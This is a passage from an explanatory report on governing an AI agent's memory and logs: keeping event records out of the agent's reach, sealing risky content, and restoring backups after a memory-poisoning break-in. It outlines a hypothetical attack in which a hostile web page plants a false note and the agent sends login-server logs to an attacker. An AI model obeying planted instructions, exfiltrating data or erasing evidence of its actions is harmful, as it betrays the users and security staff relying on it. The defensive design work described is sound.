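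Customers with zero data retention had the strongest protection because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Enterprise customers were protected only because the court excluded them from the order. A company should therefore tell users that it may have to keep deleted data for legal reasons, and avoid storing anything it couldn't accept having to keep.

The order might also have been narrower if OpenAI had offered a practical way to keep only the relevant chats. OpenAI told the court that it couldn't select chats that mentioned the publishers' work. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that this claim was false, that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the order, and that it had to replace more than a million of the chats selected for a sample of 20 million (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI says the publishers are trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions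 motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

### Keeping evidence away from the agent

Like an archive, logs have to be somewhere the agent can't search, or deleting a memory entry achieves little. Marta's company could divide the records like this, with periods chosen for illustration:

| Store | What it holds | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Repair notes and preferences | The agent | Up to a year, depending on the entry |
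| Event log | What happened to each entry, without its text | Security staff | Until a year after the entry and everything derived from it are gone |
| Sealed content | The text behind risky events | Two authorized people acting together | 90 days, or longer for an open investigation |
| List of pseudonyms | Which code stands for which person | The privacy officer | As long as the event log needs it |

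An event record might show that session 5520, working for user 4821, created entry 812 on day 0 from an outside website. Microsoft advises logging every operation on memory and tracking where each memory has spread, which would help staff find notes derived from a false one. The software around the agent should write these records, and the agent should have no way to read, change or delete them. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could remove the evidence.

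Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends collecting AI activity logs in a dedicated workspace, where retention policies determine how long they remain available. Operators can therefore keep an event record longer than the memory it describes.

Replacing Marta's name with "user 4821" lets staff look for unusual activity without learning whose it is. TechGDPR points out that pseudonymized data is still personal data, so these records need a time limit too. When that limit expires, the company should delete the records and the matching entries in the list of pseudonyms.

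The sealed content needs the most protection because it could contain everything that the company kept out of memory. The software should remove passwords before sealing it, since investigators won't need a working directory password. It should also encrypt the content with keys that the agent's own account can't use. At the highest maturity level in Vought's memorandum, staff get access to logs only when they need it. The level below requires regular integrity checks, which can show whether somebody has altered a log.

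### Are logs without content any use?

Under the AEPD's "no log" policy, a shared language model wouldn't record the content of requests. But the AEPD's advice on traceability asks for records of the information used in an agent's reasoning steps, including inputs and outputs. These records are compatible with the policy because it allows a separate content log for each purpose, and each log can have its own access rules and time limit. The AEPD also recommends using pseudonyms, setting expiry periods and collecting only what traceability and security require.

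An investigator might object that a log without content can't explain much. The break-in from day 60 shows where this is true.

| What the investigator asks | Can the event log answer? |
|---|---|
| When did the agent save the false note? | Yes |
| Which website did it come from? | Yes, if the record includes the address |
| Which sessions used the note? | Yes |
| What did the page tell the agent to do? | No |
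| What was in the logs that the agent sent out? | No, though it may show how much data left and where it went |

The event log is enough to find the note, anything derived from it and the sessions that need checking. It would also show much of what federal logs are meant to show under Vought's memorandum, such as which account took an action and which items someone read, changed or destroyed.

The memorandum is also meant to help agencies work out how an attack happened. The network address and the stolen account may reveal this in an ordinary break-in, but the hostile instruction in an attack on an agent may be one sentence on a web page whose owner has since changed it. Without a copy of that sentence, investigators can only guess why the agent acted as it did.

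The OpenAI case shows what can happen when a company removes too much. In December 2025, OpenAI gave the publishers the sample of 20 million chats with more than 19 billion redactions, made mostly by an AI tool. The News Plaintiffs quote Wang as calling the result "unusable", and say that OpenAI then supplied a version with fewer redactions. The publishers needed the text because the case depended on what ChatGPT had written, but an investigator would not need the text of Marta's entries to find out who had read them.

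A reasonable compromise is to seal the text only for events that are likely to matter, such as new memories based on outside material and messages to unfamiliar addresses. An alert should stop the deletion of any related text until the investigation ends. With a 90-day limit, the company would still have the page's text if it noticed the break-in on day 60, but not if it took 122 days. Keeping the text longer would help when a break-in is discovered late, but it would also expose more text to anyone who broke into the sealed store.

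### Restoring a backup under today's rules

Restoring a backup unchanged would undo every erasure and change of access since the company made it. The condition that Lin and colleagues set to prevent this is, in simplified notation:

restored memory = *P*(*M*)

Here *M* is the memory the agent could use when the company made the backup. The company restores what remains of *M* after *P* removes everything erased since then and applies the current access rules.

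In the earlier case, Marta has her entries erased in June, and the company restores its May backup after an attack in July. Suppose Jon also moved from payroll to purchasing in June.

| Entry | What has changed since May | After the restoration |
|---|---|---|
| How to repair the directory connector | Nothing | Back in use |
| Marta's preferred contact method | Erased in June | Still erased |
| Notes on a payroll project | Jon lost access in June | Back in use, but not for Jon |
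| Summary based partly on Marta's messages | One of its sources is gone | Withheld until the software rewrites it without her messages |
| False repair note | Planted in July | Gone |
| Correct note on a new server | Saved in June | Missing until staff check it and add it again |

The list of erased entries can identify them by number instead of repeating what Marta wanted forgotten. The company must store the list outside the memory backup. Otherwise, restoring the May copy would also restore the list as it was in May, without her request. The company must also keep the list at least as long as any backup that contains the erased entries.

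The same goes for the event log. Lin and colleagues exclude it from the restoration, though it remains subject to the company's rules on erasure. If the company rewound the log to May, it would lose its record of the July attack.

The company should first restore the backup somewhere the agent can't reach, then apply the erasures and current permissions, and rebuild the summaries and search indexes before reconnecting the agent. If it reconnected the agent first, the agent could copy Marta's old entries into new notes within minutes.

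Lin and colleagues suggest repeating the deletion tests after the restoration. If the agent reveals Marta's contact preference again, the restoration has brought it back.

Restoring the whole memory can erase useful later entries, such as the June note on the new server. Lin and colleagues also describe a more selective method, which traces the steps that depended on a faulty memory and redoes only those. It keeps more of the agent's later work, but some faults came back in testing. Neither method can undo what the agent has already done outside its memory, such as sending the login server's logs to an attacker.
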